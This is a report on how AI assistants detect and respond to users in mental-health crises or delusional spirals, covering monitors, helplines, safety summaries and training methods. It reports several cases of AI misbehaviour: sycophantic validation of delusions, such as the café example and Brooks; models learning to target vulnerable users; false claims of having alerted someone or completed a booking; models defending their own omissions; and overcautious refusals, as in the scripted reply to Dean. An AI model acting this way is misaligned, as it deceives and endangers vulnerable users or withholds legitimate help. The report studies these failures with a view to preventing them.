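| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| Llama | +0.018 | −0.019 | −0.014 |
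| Qwen | +0.020 | −0.017 | −0.012 |

One simulated user daydreamed about running a café. When GPT-5 didn't receive the user's score, it called the café's name "inevitable" and later wrote that it "truly sounds like memory rather than fantasy". The score rose from 0.42 to 0.90 over 17 messages. When GPT-5 did receive the score, it replied that an idea can start to feel certain because it keeps coming back, and that naming the café didn't mean it existed. This time the score fell to 0.21.

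The reversal is striking for such a small change, and it needs no retraining. But a language model played the user, and language models tend to go along with whatever they are talking to. Ten messages into the café conversation, the simulated user says the idea is weaker than it was "a few days ago", although no days have passed. A real person with a fixed belief might argue, or find a chatbot that agrees. Shimgekar and colleagues warn that a lower score means a change in language and is not evidence of a weaker belief.

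The experiment also can't show that the score itself mattered. The word "delusion" in the instructions may have been enough to make the model careful, and the researchers did not test a fixed warning or a random score. They gave scores only to models talking to users from the delusion-related forums, so the effect of a false alarm on other users, such as a cook or an engineer, is unknown. The evidence for the original rise is also weaker than it looks. When the researchers did not match the two groups of users on how they wrote, GPT-5's conversations showed no rise (−0.001 per turn) and Qwen's rose only slightly (+0.004), although scores still fell when the models received them.

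Finally, the model saw a score for one message at a time, which is poorly suited to a slow decline.

### Suggesting a break or changing the model

ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI gives no figures on whether people take one. A timed suggestion is easy to dismiss and can interrupt someone who has just started to explain what is wrong. A suggestion probably works better when it refers to the user's situation and makes clear that they can resume the conversation after some sleep.

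A company can also pass the conversation to another model. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would move conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The best-known success from switching models happened by accident, when Brooks took his theory to Gemini.

Anthropic's test with old conversations resembled a handover because a newer model took over from an older one. By that evidence, a handover works much better for an explicit crisis than for flattery. Anthropic's explanation is that the model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. A company could instead ask the new model to assess the conversation as an outsider before it replies to the user. Gemini was in roughly that position with Brooks. Any handover may change the assistant's manner abruptly, and a user who is attached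 to it may feel abandoned while already in distress.

### Safety summaries

When a user starts a new conversation, the assistant can lose the warning signs from earlier ones. Someone may write on Monday that they want to die, then open a new chat on Wednesday and ask an ordinary-looking question about a medicine. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes notes called *safety summaries* that are meant to prevent this loss.

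A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses the note in a later conversation only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then refuse to give details, try to calm the situation or steer the user towards something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation to consider and how long the note should remain in use.

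The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and does not intend them as a general memory of the user. They wouldn't have helped Brooks while he believed in his discovery, or the man with insomnia, because neither was talking about harming anyone.

OpenAI tested its updates on conversations designed to be difficult and reported how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

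| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | +50% | +16% |
| Across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | +39% | +52% |

The gains within one conversation presumably come from the new training and policies that OpenAI introduced at the same time, because a model that can read the whole conversation doesn't need a note about it.

OpenAI does not give the rates behind these percentages. A relative gain of 50% could be a rise from 20% to 30% of responses, which would be poor, or from 60% to 90%, which would be good. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the old rate in long suicide and self-harm conversations can't have been above 67%. So ChatGPT was failing at least a third of these tests before the update, and may still be failing most of them.

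Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because a mistake in a note carries over into later conversations. If a note recorded that Dean had described walking to a bridge but left out the detective, ChatGPT might treat him as suicidal whenever he asked about a location for the book.

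OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This is good evidence that the average user loses nothing, but the result would barely change if the few people with a wrong summary were harmed. OpenAI has not published how many summaries are about people who were never in danger. Its announcement gives no retention period and mentions no way for users to read or correct a summary.

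### Offering a helpline

All three large assistants point users to helplines. On Claude.ai, a separate classifier scans the conversation and shows a banner when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says users can dismiss the banner for about two hours, and that it may also offer a five-minute safety plan from Koko, a non-profit. A safety plan lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Anthropic says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does, so it also shows the banner for fiction centred on suicide, and Dean would see one.

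Google's Gemini has two levels of response. When a conversation suggests a suicidal crisis, Gemini shows a card that connects the user to a hotline by phone, chat, text or the web. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* that the card stays on screen once the user has engaged with it. When mental health comes up without signs of an immediate crisis, Gemini shows a milder "Help is available" panel.

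These additions matter because the assistants' own replies can be incomplete. Transluce found that, apart from the banners, consumer chatbots were not generally safer than the same models outside the app. In an October TIME article, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported the DistressBench finding that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help.

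Rein and colleagues counted a crisis as recognised when a model met every criterion the clinicians had written for recognising it. Models did this in 36,337 of the scored conversations. In 12,824 of them (35.3%), the model then missed at least one action the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

A reply could fail for missing one action, so the headline makes these failures sound worse than they were. The usual problem was vague or incomplete advice. The researchers read 200 of the failures and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77.0% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered nothing, or about 2% of all the recognised crises. The scoring was also strict because it counted only the final reply. In 21% of the failures from longer conversations, the model had mentioned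 a source of help earlier and did not repeat it.

Models often defend omissions in their replies. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own replies that had missed a criterion, alongside another reply that met it. The models mostly preferred their own, even though they could usually identify the reply that met the criterion once they knew what it was. When the missing item was resources, 39.4% of the models' explanations defended the omission. The models may sometimes be right, since a reply crammed with phone numbers can seem dismissive, but the experiment could not determine whether they were.

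Even a good referral may not be enough. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. She had spent months confiding in ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist called Harry, in a log of nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT did recommend the American crisis line, 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected with a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

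The companies could measure part of this by counting how many people who see a banner go on to contact a helpline, but they don't seem to have published such figures.

### Bringing in other people

Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name another adult as a Trusted Contact, who must accept within a week. If the monitor detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up and that they should check in with the user, without any quotations from the chat.

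This design gets the user's consent in advance, has a person check the alarm, and warns the user, who then has a chance to speak first. But the feature only helps people who turn it on. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes a producer who set up a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it, the chatbot replied at first that it couldn't see such a feature. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers.

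The people at greatest risk may be the least likely to sign up. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. A notification can also do harm when it reaches the wrong person, such as a partner whose behaviour is causing the distress.

OpenAI's reviewers decide whether to send a message, but they don't join the conversation. Gemini's hotline card comes closer to bringing in a trained person, because the user can start chatting with a counsellor immediately. But a helpline counsellor normally knows nothing about the earlier conversation. Anthropic, for example, does not send conversations to helplines or to Koko. This protects the user's privacy, but someone who has just spent two hours explaining their situation has to start again. An assistant could offer to help the user write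 a short summary to take with them, so that the user chooses what to share.

### Ending the conversation

Anthropic lets Claude end conversations, a feature introduced mainly for users who persist with abuse or harmful requests. It instructs Claude not to end a conversation when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Character.AI, a companion service, took a broader step in November 2025 by closing open-ended chat to everyone under 18.

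Ending the conversation might have interrupted Brooks's spiral for an evening, though he could have started a new one. In a crisis, ending the conversation takes away the only thing the person was talking to. DistressBench found that one model's safety filter did something similar by mistake, returning no text in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that rewarded refusals would have counted these empty responses as successes.

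### When intervening does harm

The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that part of a chatbot's appeal is that it is always available and doesn't judge. A user who has finally described something they are ashamed of may reasonably feel rejected if the reply is a standard paragraph with a phone number. But an assistant can offer help without withdrawing. In Claude's case, a separate system displays a banner with the number, and Anthropic's protocol asks Claude to remain supportive while it appears, so the user can see the number and keep talking.

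More troubling, users may learn which words set off an alarm and stop using them. Rottenberg's therapist, parents and best friend did not know that she was suicidal. She may have told ChatGPT because it would not tell anyone, and she might never have confided in an assistant that reported such things. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes instead that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to people. Both could be true. Confiding in an assistant has limited value if nobody who hears can act, but an assistant can't even suggest a helpline to users who are too scared to confide in it.

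Companies can reduce this risk by explaining in advance what leads to an alert, and by involving other people only when the evidence is strong. They will struggle to check whether this works, because if alarming messages become rarer after an intervention, users may be feeling better or may have become more careful, and the chat logs would look the same. Companies would need a separate measure, such as a confidential questionnaire, to tell the two apart.

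The remaining objection is that adults are entitled to write bleak novels, discuss death or believe strange things without correction from software. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) lists respect for people's agency, accuracy and practical judgement as requirements for such conversations. Mild responses hardly conflict with that agency, since a user can ignore a question or dismiss a banner, but refusing a request or contacting someone without permission conflicts with it more.

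A crisis or a delusion can sometimes impair the judgement that would otherwise deserve respect. This is the usual defence, but it can't be assumed to apply to everyone flagged by a monitor with many false alarms. It is better to let people decide beforehand. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, told NPR that her team had held focus groups with people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts, and that the participants wanted to choose a trusted contact while they were thinking clearly. The same approach could cover delusions. A user could ask the assistant in advance to speak up if they stop sleeping or begin to believe that they have made a world-changing discovery.

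### Two replies to Dean

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm over Dean's 4 a.m. message about the bridge scene and his lack of sleep.

A scripted assistant declines to write the scene. It tells Dean it is sorry he is going through this, says he is not alone, and gives him a crisis line number. Dean answers that the scene is for the book. The assistant repeats the message in slightly different words, and he closes the chat. On Friday he asks for the scene again, but leaves out the remark about sleep and says a friend is writing the novel. The assistant writes it, and the monitor's estimate falls.

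An adapted assistant asks about the sleep before helping with the scene, because that part is certainly about Dean. It also says that the detective seems to be in a very dark place and asks how much of that comes from Dean's own week. If Dean explains that the warehouse has moved him to nights and he's writing on his break, the assistant can believe him and help with the chapter, one message later than it otherwise would have.

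Suppose he writes instead that some of it is his. The assistant asks plainly whether he is thinking of killing himself. He says he sometimes does on the drive home but isn't going to do anything. The assistant puts off work on the scene, gives him the crisis line in one sentence and asks whether anyone is at home. It also takes back Monday's statement that he didn't need anyone else's opinion, and asks who he might show the chapter to.

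The adapted reply depends on the assistant having access to Monday's conversation, and Dean can still lie to it. If he had written that he was already at a bridge, this reply would be wrong, and the assistant should instead give the emergency number first and leave the questions about sleep for later.

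## Training the behaviour into a model

The adapted assistant noticed that Dean might be in trouble and then changed its reply. A company can train one model to do both, or use a separate monitor to detect possible trouble.

An assistant that monitors itself already has the whole conversation in its context, so the extra cost is small. But whatever has distorted its replies may also distort its judgement, as when ChatGPT listed Allan Brooks's warning signs and explained them away. A separate model didn't write the earlier replies, so it has no reason to defend them, but having it read every message costs more. Showing it only the latest few messages, as Moore and colleagues did with their classifier, saves money but prevents it from detecting a slow decline.

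The assistant can also assess the user in a separate step before it replies. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) tested this in 4,200 simulated conversations with six models. Each simulated user became more distressed over 16 turns and talked about suicide, self-harm or hurting others in the last four. Every conversation had two versions, one in which the user also had a delusion and one in which they were only distressed.

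The models recognised distress about equally often in both versions, but some directed users with delusions to help up to 4.5 times less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. This failure was associated with accepting the user's premises, not with warmth about their feelings, so a company doesn't have to train its model to be less warm.

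Having the model assess the user's distress first made it safer with users who were only distressed, but not with users who had delusions. Asking the model whether the user had delusional beliefs, then having it write itself a recommendation for the reply, helped more. Even then, it referred users with delusions less often than other users. The models that most often supported delusions were also unreliable at recognising them, so self-monitoring was weakest in those models.

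This suggests pairing a weak assistant with a stronger monitor. The monitor doesn't have to write the reply. In Shimgekar and colleagues' experiment, it only supplied a score. *MIThinker* (2026) trains a small model to write private guidance for a counselling agent before each of its turns.

### Behaviour that changes over a long conversation

The case for a separate monitor is stronger if assistants change as they talk. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such changes in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3). They averaged each model's activations as it played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the result from its average when it answered as itself. The difference is a direction in the model's activations, and a high reading along it means that the model is close to its usual character.

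Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. In one discussion of AI consciousness, the user mentioned that their family was worried, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real".

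The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would fall along this direction, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's character therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, and a conversation drifts largely because the user's messages do. This suggests that a change of subject can bring the model back. In one example, practical questions returned Qwen to its usual character after a prompt had made it play a criminal.

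Lu and colleagues also found a way to stop the drift without retraining. It changes the activations at several layers of the model:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the direction (scaled to length 1), h·v is the reading along it, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If τ is 5 and the reading is 2, the formula adds 3v and brings the reading up to 5. A reading of 7 stays as it is. Applying this minimum cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests.

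However, those harmful replies came from prompts that told the model to play a bad character, not from conversations with vulnerable users. The evidence for vulnerable users is a few replayed conversations in which the user's messages stayed the same whatever the model said. The capped models behaved better in these conversations. For example, Llama recognised suicidal thoughts as serious distress with the cap, but endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind without it.

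In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) altered the activations of small open models to make them harmful, so that they could search for instructions that would make the models safer. This method produces bad conversations whenever researchers need them, but an instruction that restrains a model made harmful this way may not work on one that has gradually become harmful by itself.

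*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied a less dramatic failure. GPT-5.2 played 50 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3. GPT-5.2 also judged the replies, and each conversation ended when the assistant crossed a boundary, for example by guaranteeing that everything would be fine, acting as a therapist or presenting itself as the patient's main support.

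| How the patient applied pressure | Conversations with a breach | Average turn of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a script of rising pressure | 87.3% | 9.21 |
| Adapted to the assistant's last reply | 88% | 4.64 |

About half of the breaches were false certainty. Direct medical advice was rare.

An assistant whose behaviour never changed could produce results similar to those Cheng and colleagues describe as gradual erosion. If it had a 10% chance of a breach on every turn, 88% of its 20-turn conversations would contain a breach, with the first at turn 7 on average. The scripted breaches came slightly later, as expected when the patient starts gently and pushes harder. The study does show that testing single messages would miss most of these failures. The DelusionEval experiment is better evidence that conversation length matters, because it tested models on real logs with more or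 less of the earlier conversation included.

### From a written policy to a trained model

Training starts with a written policy that describes the situations an assistant will meet and what good and bad replies look like. For Dean's 4 a.m. message, the policy might be to ask about his sleep before writing the scene, and not to refuse just because the subject is dark. Clinicians then write ideal replies to sample conversations and rate the model's replies.

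In *fine-tuning*, the company continues the model's training on these examples to make it more likely to write replies like the clinicians'. If the assistant makes no earlier mistakes in any of the examples, the model learns how to begin well but not how to recover. Newer Claude models usually kept flattering users when they took over a conversation full of flattery, so some examples should probably include earlier mistakes by the assistant, followed by a correction.

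In *preference training*, someone chooses the better reply in each of many pairs, and the model is trained to be more likely to write replies like the chosen ones. The model also learns what to avoid from the worse replies, which it can't do from good examples alone.

Neither method requires the model to get through a whole conversation, but *reinforcement learning* can. The model talks to a simulated user, a program scores the conversation (the score is called the reward), and training makes the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely.

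Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It held therapy sessions of ten turns, five for each side, with simulated patients drawn from about 13,000 profiles. A language model then rated nine skills used in cognitive behavioural therapy from 0 to 6 and checked for four safety violations, such as failing to address a crisis:

reward = sum of (skill rating ÷ 6) − 0.1 × number of safety violations

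In ratings by two licensed practitioners, the average skill score, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the rate of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The automatic judge gave almost the same skill scores (0.16 and 0.59), so the model had not just learned to score well with the judge.

The weights in the formula are odd, though, because one extra point on a single skill adds 0.17 to the reward, while ignoring a suicidal patient subtracts 0.1. A session that missed the crisis but had a better agenda could therefore earn a higher reward than one that caught it. Violations fell anyway, but a company would want a penalty too large for better technique to offset. The reward also measures how well the model performs therapy rather than whether patients get better.

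Reinforcement learning is also hard to get working. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) considered it for a small therapy model but abandoned it after repeated training failures, which the paper attributes partly to the difficulty of designing a smooth reward. The paper used fine-tuning and preference training instead.

A single reward for a whole conversation also doesn't show which reply helped. *MIMESIS* (2026) addresses this by turning the simulated user's private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. The model learns from these notes during training but has access only to the conversation when it talks to users.

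### OpenAI's October 2025 update

The best-documented attempt to train this behaviour into a widely used assistant is the GPT-5 update that OpenAI described in October 2025. The company's guides to conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance define ideal and undesired replies. Undesired replies include those that affirm beliefs that have no basis in reality and may be related to distress. The guide on reliance distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that interferes with relationships, obligations or well-being.

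More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, analysed or rated the model's replies, or advised on the approach. In one published example, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people. ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to the good things people give the user, "not replace them". It then asks what makes talking to it easier, which is reasonable but also keeps the conversation going.

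OpenAI measured the results in three ways. "Undesired" in the table means any reply that fell short of the guide.

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall according to clinicians | Automated score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

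The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on more than 1,800 replies, whereas the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5, so the columns are hard to reconcile. By the automated score, the new model failed 8% of the time on psychosis and mania, and the August version 73%. If clinicians also found that the new model failed 8% of the time, a 39% improvement would mean that GPT-4o had failed only 13% of the time. It seems unlikely that GPT-4o was that much better than its successor. The automated scorer was probably more lenient than the clinicians, or it scored very different conversations.

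The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies. If half of the replies were undesired, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, which would put the clinicians about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Their disagreement doesn't cancel out the improvement, because individual differences tend to average out over many replies. But a company that trains on such ratings has to decide whose judgement to follow on about a quarter of replies, and the model will learn the judgements it chooses.

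OpenAI did not publish its training method or the clinicians' raw failure rates. It had also started moving sensitive conversations to safer models, so training may not account for all of the improvement in real use.

OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm, yet its May 2026 results imply an earlier success rate of at most 67% on a test of such conversations. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI deliberately makes its tests hard enough that models keep failing some of them, but outsiders then can't tell how much the models have improved. Independent tests do suggest progress. GPT-5.5 rarely supported delusions in Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, although Claude Haiku 4.5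 did equally well without OpenAI's programme.

### How approval teaches the opposite

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for training on what users prefer in the moment while neglecting longer-term consequences. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly this can go. The researchers took a small version of Llama that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users it talked to.

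In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs up if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else sensible advice, so a company that looked at average behaviour would have seen almost nothing wrong.

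The simulated users were crude, and the descriptions made the vulnerable ones easier to identify than they would be in real life. But the model looked for vulnerable people without being told to, because that was the way to get the most approval.

When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, this almost never stopped it from giving the harmful advice. The model usually justified the advice as good for the user. This is another reason not to rely on self-monitoring, because the training that distorts an assistant's replies can also distort its account of them.

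Rewarding long-term welfare directly is hard because the result comes late. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem. If a user feels worse after three weeks and 1,000 replies, the company can't tell which replies contributed, or whether the user's job did. A thumbs up arrives immediately and applies to one reply, so training drifts towards replies that earn one.

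### Rewarding what happens later

A company can reduce the problem by asking users for a rating after they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. For instance, a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution will be pleased if the assistant wrongly says that one in the shop has it, and will discover the error only when the television arrives.

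An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. The researchers therefore had a language model play a customer who talked to the assistant, decided what to buy, and gave a rating only after learning how the purchase turned out. The outcome depended on the product's real features, so the assistant could not improve it by making false claims.

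Two hundred people then tested the trained assistants. Each person rated the assistant after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
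| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Buying nothing counts as a benefit of 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1, so people would have done better on average to buy nothing than to listen to the assistant trained on immediate ratings. Yet they rated the two assistants almost the same at the time, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings could not have told them apart.

The method is harder to apply to someone's mental state than to a television's resolution, because what the assistant says can change the user, including the standards by which the user judges the outcome. People who had acted on false beliefs that Claude encouraged mostly still approved of the conversations afterwards. Hindsight corrects a reward only if the person has found out the truth by the time they judge the conversation.

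Other researchers base the reward on how a simulated user feels. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 play people with problems such as academic stress or conflicts with others, in conversations of up to ten turns. DeepSeek-V3 updated the simulated user's emotion score, from 0 to 100, after every reply, and the reward was the final score divided by 100. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of emotional support, close to the 79.9 scored by a GPT-4o version from spring 2025. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%.

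*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses a reward based only on the next turn. A reply earns the reward if the simulated user feels better after it than after the alternatives.

Both rewards depend on more than the reply itself, but they still measure mood. A simulated Brooks would have scored close to 100 for three weeks. The instructions in RLVER give the model the goal of improving its friend's mood or bringing the two of them closer. A model that pursued closeness with a lonely user could encourage the reliance that OpenAI was trying to reduce.

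A reward can measure something other than mood. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), a chatbot explains a hospital discharge note to a simulated patient, who then answers questions about it. The reward depends on those answers, so being pleasant doesn't raise it if the patient hasn't understood. A company could apply the same idea to well-being by asking a simulated user, after several conversations, whether they had slept or seen a friend. But the simulator would have to invent those answers, whereas the patient's answers can be checked against the discharge note. None of these experiments used the later welfare of real people as a reward.

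Anderson and colleagues propose that companies start with an optional mode, trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach who challenges them. Brooks, who asked for a reality check more than 50 times, might well have chosen the coach. Asking people to opt in would also make it easier to get their consent to follow-up questions, but those who think nothing is wrong may not opt in.

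### How the training can fail

The easiest way to do well on a test of crisis conversations is to refer everyone to a professional. Aquilina and colleagues' measure of intervention, for example, records whether a reply directs the user to support. A model trained to maximise this measure could add a hotline number to every reply, including replies to novelists and to nurses asking about overdoses. Training therefore needs many harmless conversations that look alarming, with a penalty for unnecessary referrals.

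A model can also adapt to the habits of the simulator. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user in both training and testing by default, so part of the rise to 79.2 may reflect DeepSeek-V3's particular preferences. With the same kind of simulated user, the model improved less in everyday chat, from 37.8 to 62.1. Versions that were not required to think before replying tended to settle on phrases such as "You're not alone", which are safe with almost any simulated user but show little understanding of a particular person.

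Varying the simulated users should help, but only if they vary as real people do. Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SimAI* that most simulators ignore the psychological causes of what people write. They built their simulator from 516 psychotherapy cases, modelling how a person's psychological factors affect one another.

Training can also improve a safety score without making the assistant safer. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful advice by adding standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. The model still encouraged the vulnerable users almost as much, but it did better on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which included no users like those it had learned to target. A company should therefore also test a model on the kinds of conversation in which its training could have rewarded harm.

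Finally, an assistant can learn to claim that it is monitoring the user, or has called for help, when it has done neither. ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had flagged his conversation for human review, and a rater who saw only the text might have given that reply the highest score. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, a booking tool failed and users could not see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

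The claim "I've alerted someone" is just as hard for a user to check. In Cheng and colleagues' study, Gemini made a similar promise to a simulated man who had recently stopped drinking. It said that it couldn't start a conversation or notice a missed check-in, but still agreed to strict, confidential nightly check-ins.

A company can prevent this by scoring such claims against a log of what the system did. If the assistant says it has raised an alarm and the log contains none, the reply should get the lowest possible reward, however caring it sounds.

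## Validating against expert labels and simulated users

A company that has built a monitor, or trained the assistant itself to watch for deterioration, can start testing it without waiting to learn what happens to users. Clinicians read conversations and record what they find, and the company compares the monitor's output with these *reference labels*. The company also has the assistant talk to simulated users in distress. It needs both tests because an assistant can recognise a crisis and still handle it badly.

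### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of conversations that two raters label the same way, but it is misleading when the problem is rare. If a clinician finds a crisis in 30 of 1,000 conversations, a monitor that never flags a crisis still agrees with the clinician on 97% of them.

| | Clinician finds a crisis | Clinician finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alarm | 1 | 21 |
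| Monitor raises no alarm | 29 | 949 |

They agree on 950 conversations, or 95%. But the monitor caught only one crisis in 30, which is about what it would have caught by raising 22 alarms at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater had assigned labels at random in the same proportions as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, p_e is 0.03 × 0.022 + 0.97 × 0.978, or 0.9493, so kappa is about 0.01. A monitor that caught 25 of the 30 crises and raised 45 false alarms would also agree with the clinician 95% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.48. Values of 1 and 0 mean the same for two related statistics, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation.

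Kappa doesn't show whether a classifier flags too much or too little. The classifier that Moore and colleagues ran on the logs of 19 harmed users agreed with human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (kappa of 0.57 and 0.61). Yet in a random sample, it flagged the target behaviours about twice as often as a majority of the raters did.

Kappa can also seem too low. In DistressBench, Rein and colleagues' test of crisis conversations, clinicians judged whether replies made clear that the assistant was no substitute for professional care. Pairs of clinicians agreed 92.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.27, because about 95% of the replies contained no such disclaimer. Rein and colleagues consider kappa misleading here and prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which is 0.92. For a monitor of rare events, though, the low kappa is a useful warning, because these figures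 imply that when one clinician found a disclaimer, another agreed only about three times in ten.

### What clinicians agree on

The mental health company Spring Health leads VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked the test's automatic grades against clinicians' ratings. Language models played ten people with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it and guided the user to human help. They could rate each point as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant.

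| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| Model judge (GPT-4o) with the clinicians' consensus | 0.81 |
| Clinicians and model judge together, as equal raters | 0.76 |

The 0.81 doesn't mean that the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus cancels out some individual quirks and so is easier to agree with than any one person. The last row is the fairer comparison, and it shows that the judge was about as consistent as another clinician. The judge was less reliable on the worst replies. It missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm, depending on which model served as the judge.

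The clinicians were unanimous on about three-quarters of the ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm, the two extremes. This is partly because, under the scoring rules, a single harmful element is enough for the worst rating.

The chatbots rarely missed the risk, but they often failed to follow up on it. In 53% of the ratings on follow-up, the clinicians saw a high potential for harm because the chatbot never established whether the user was suicidal or in danger.

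VERA-MH can show that a model judge applies a particular set of rules much as six clinicians do. All six worked for Spring Health, trained together and received feedback during the study, so other clinicians might agree less.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found little agreement among three psychiatrists who rated 360 replies from language models on eight aspects of safety and quality. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Interviews showed that they had different clinical philosophies, which put safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context first. Averaging such ratings can produce a label that no rater agrees with, such as "adequate" for a reply that one psychiatrist thinks is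 negligent and another thinks is excellent.

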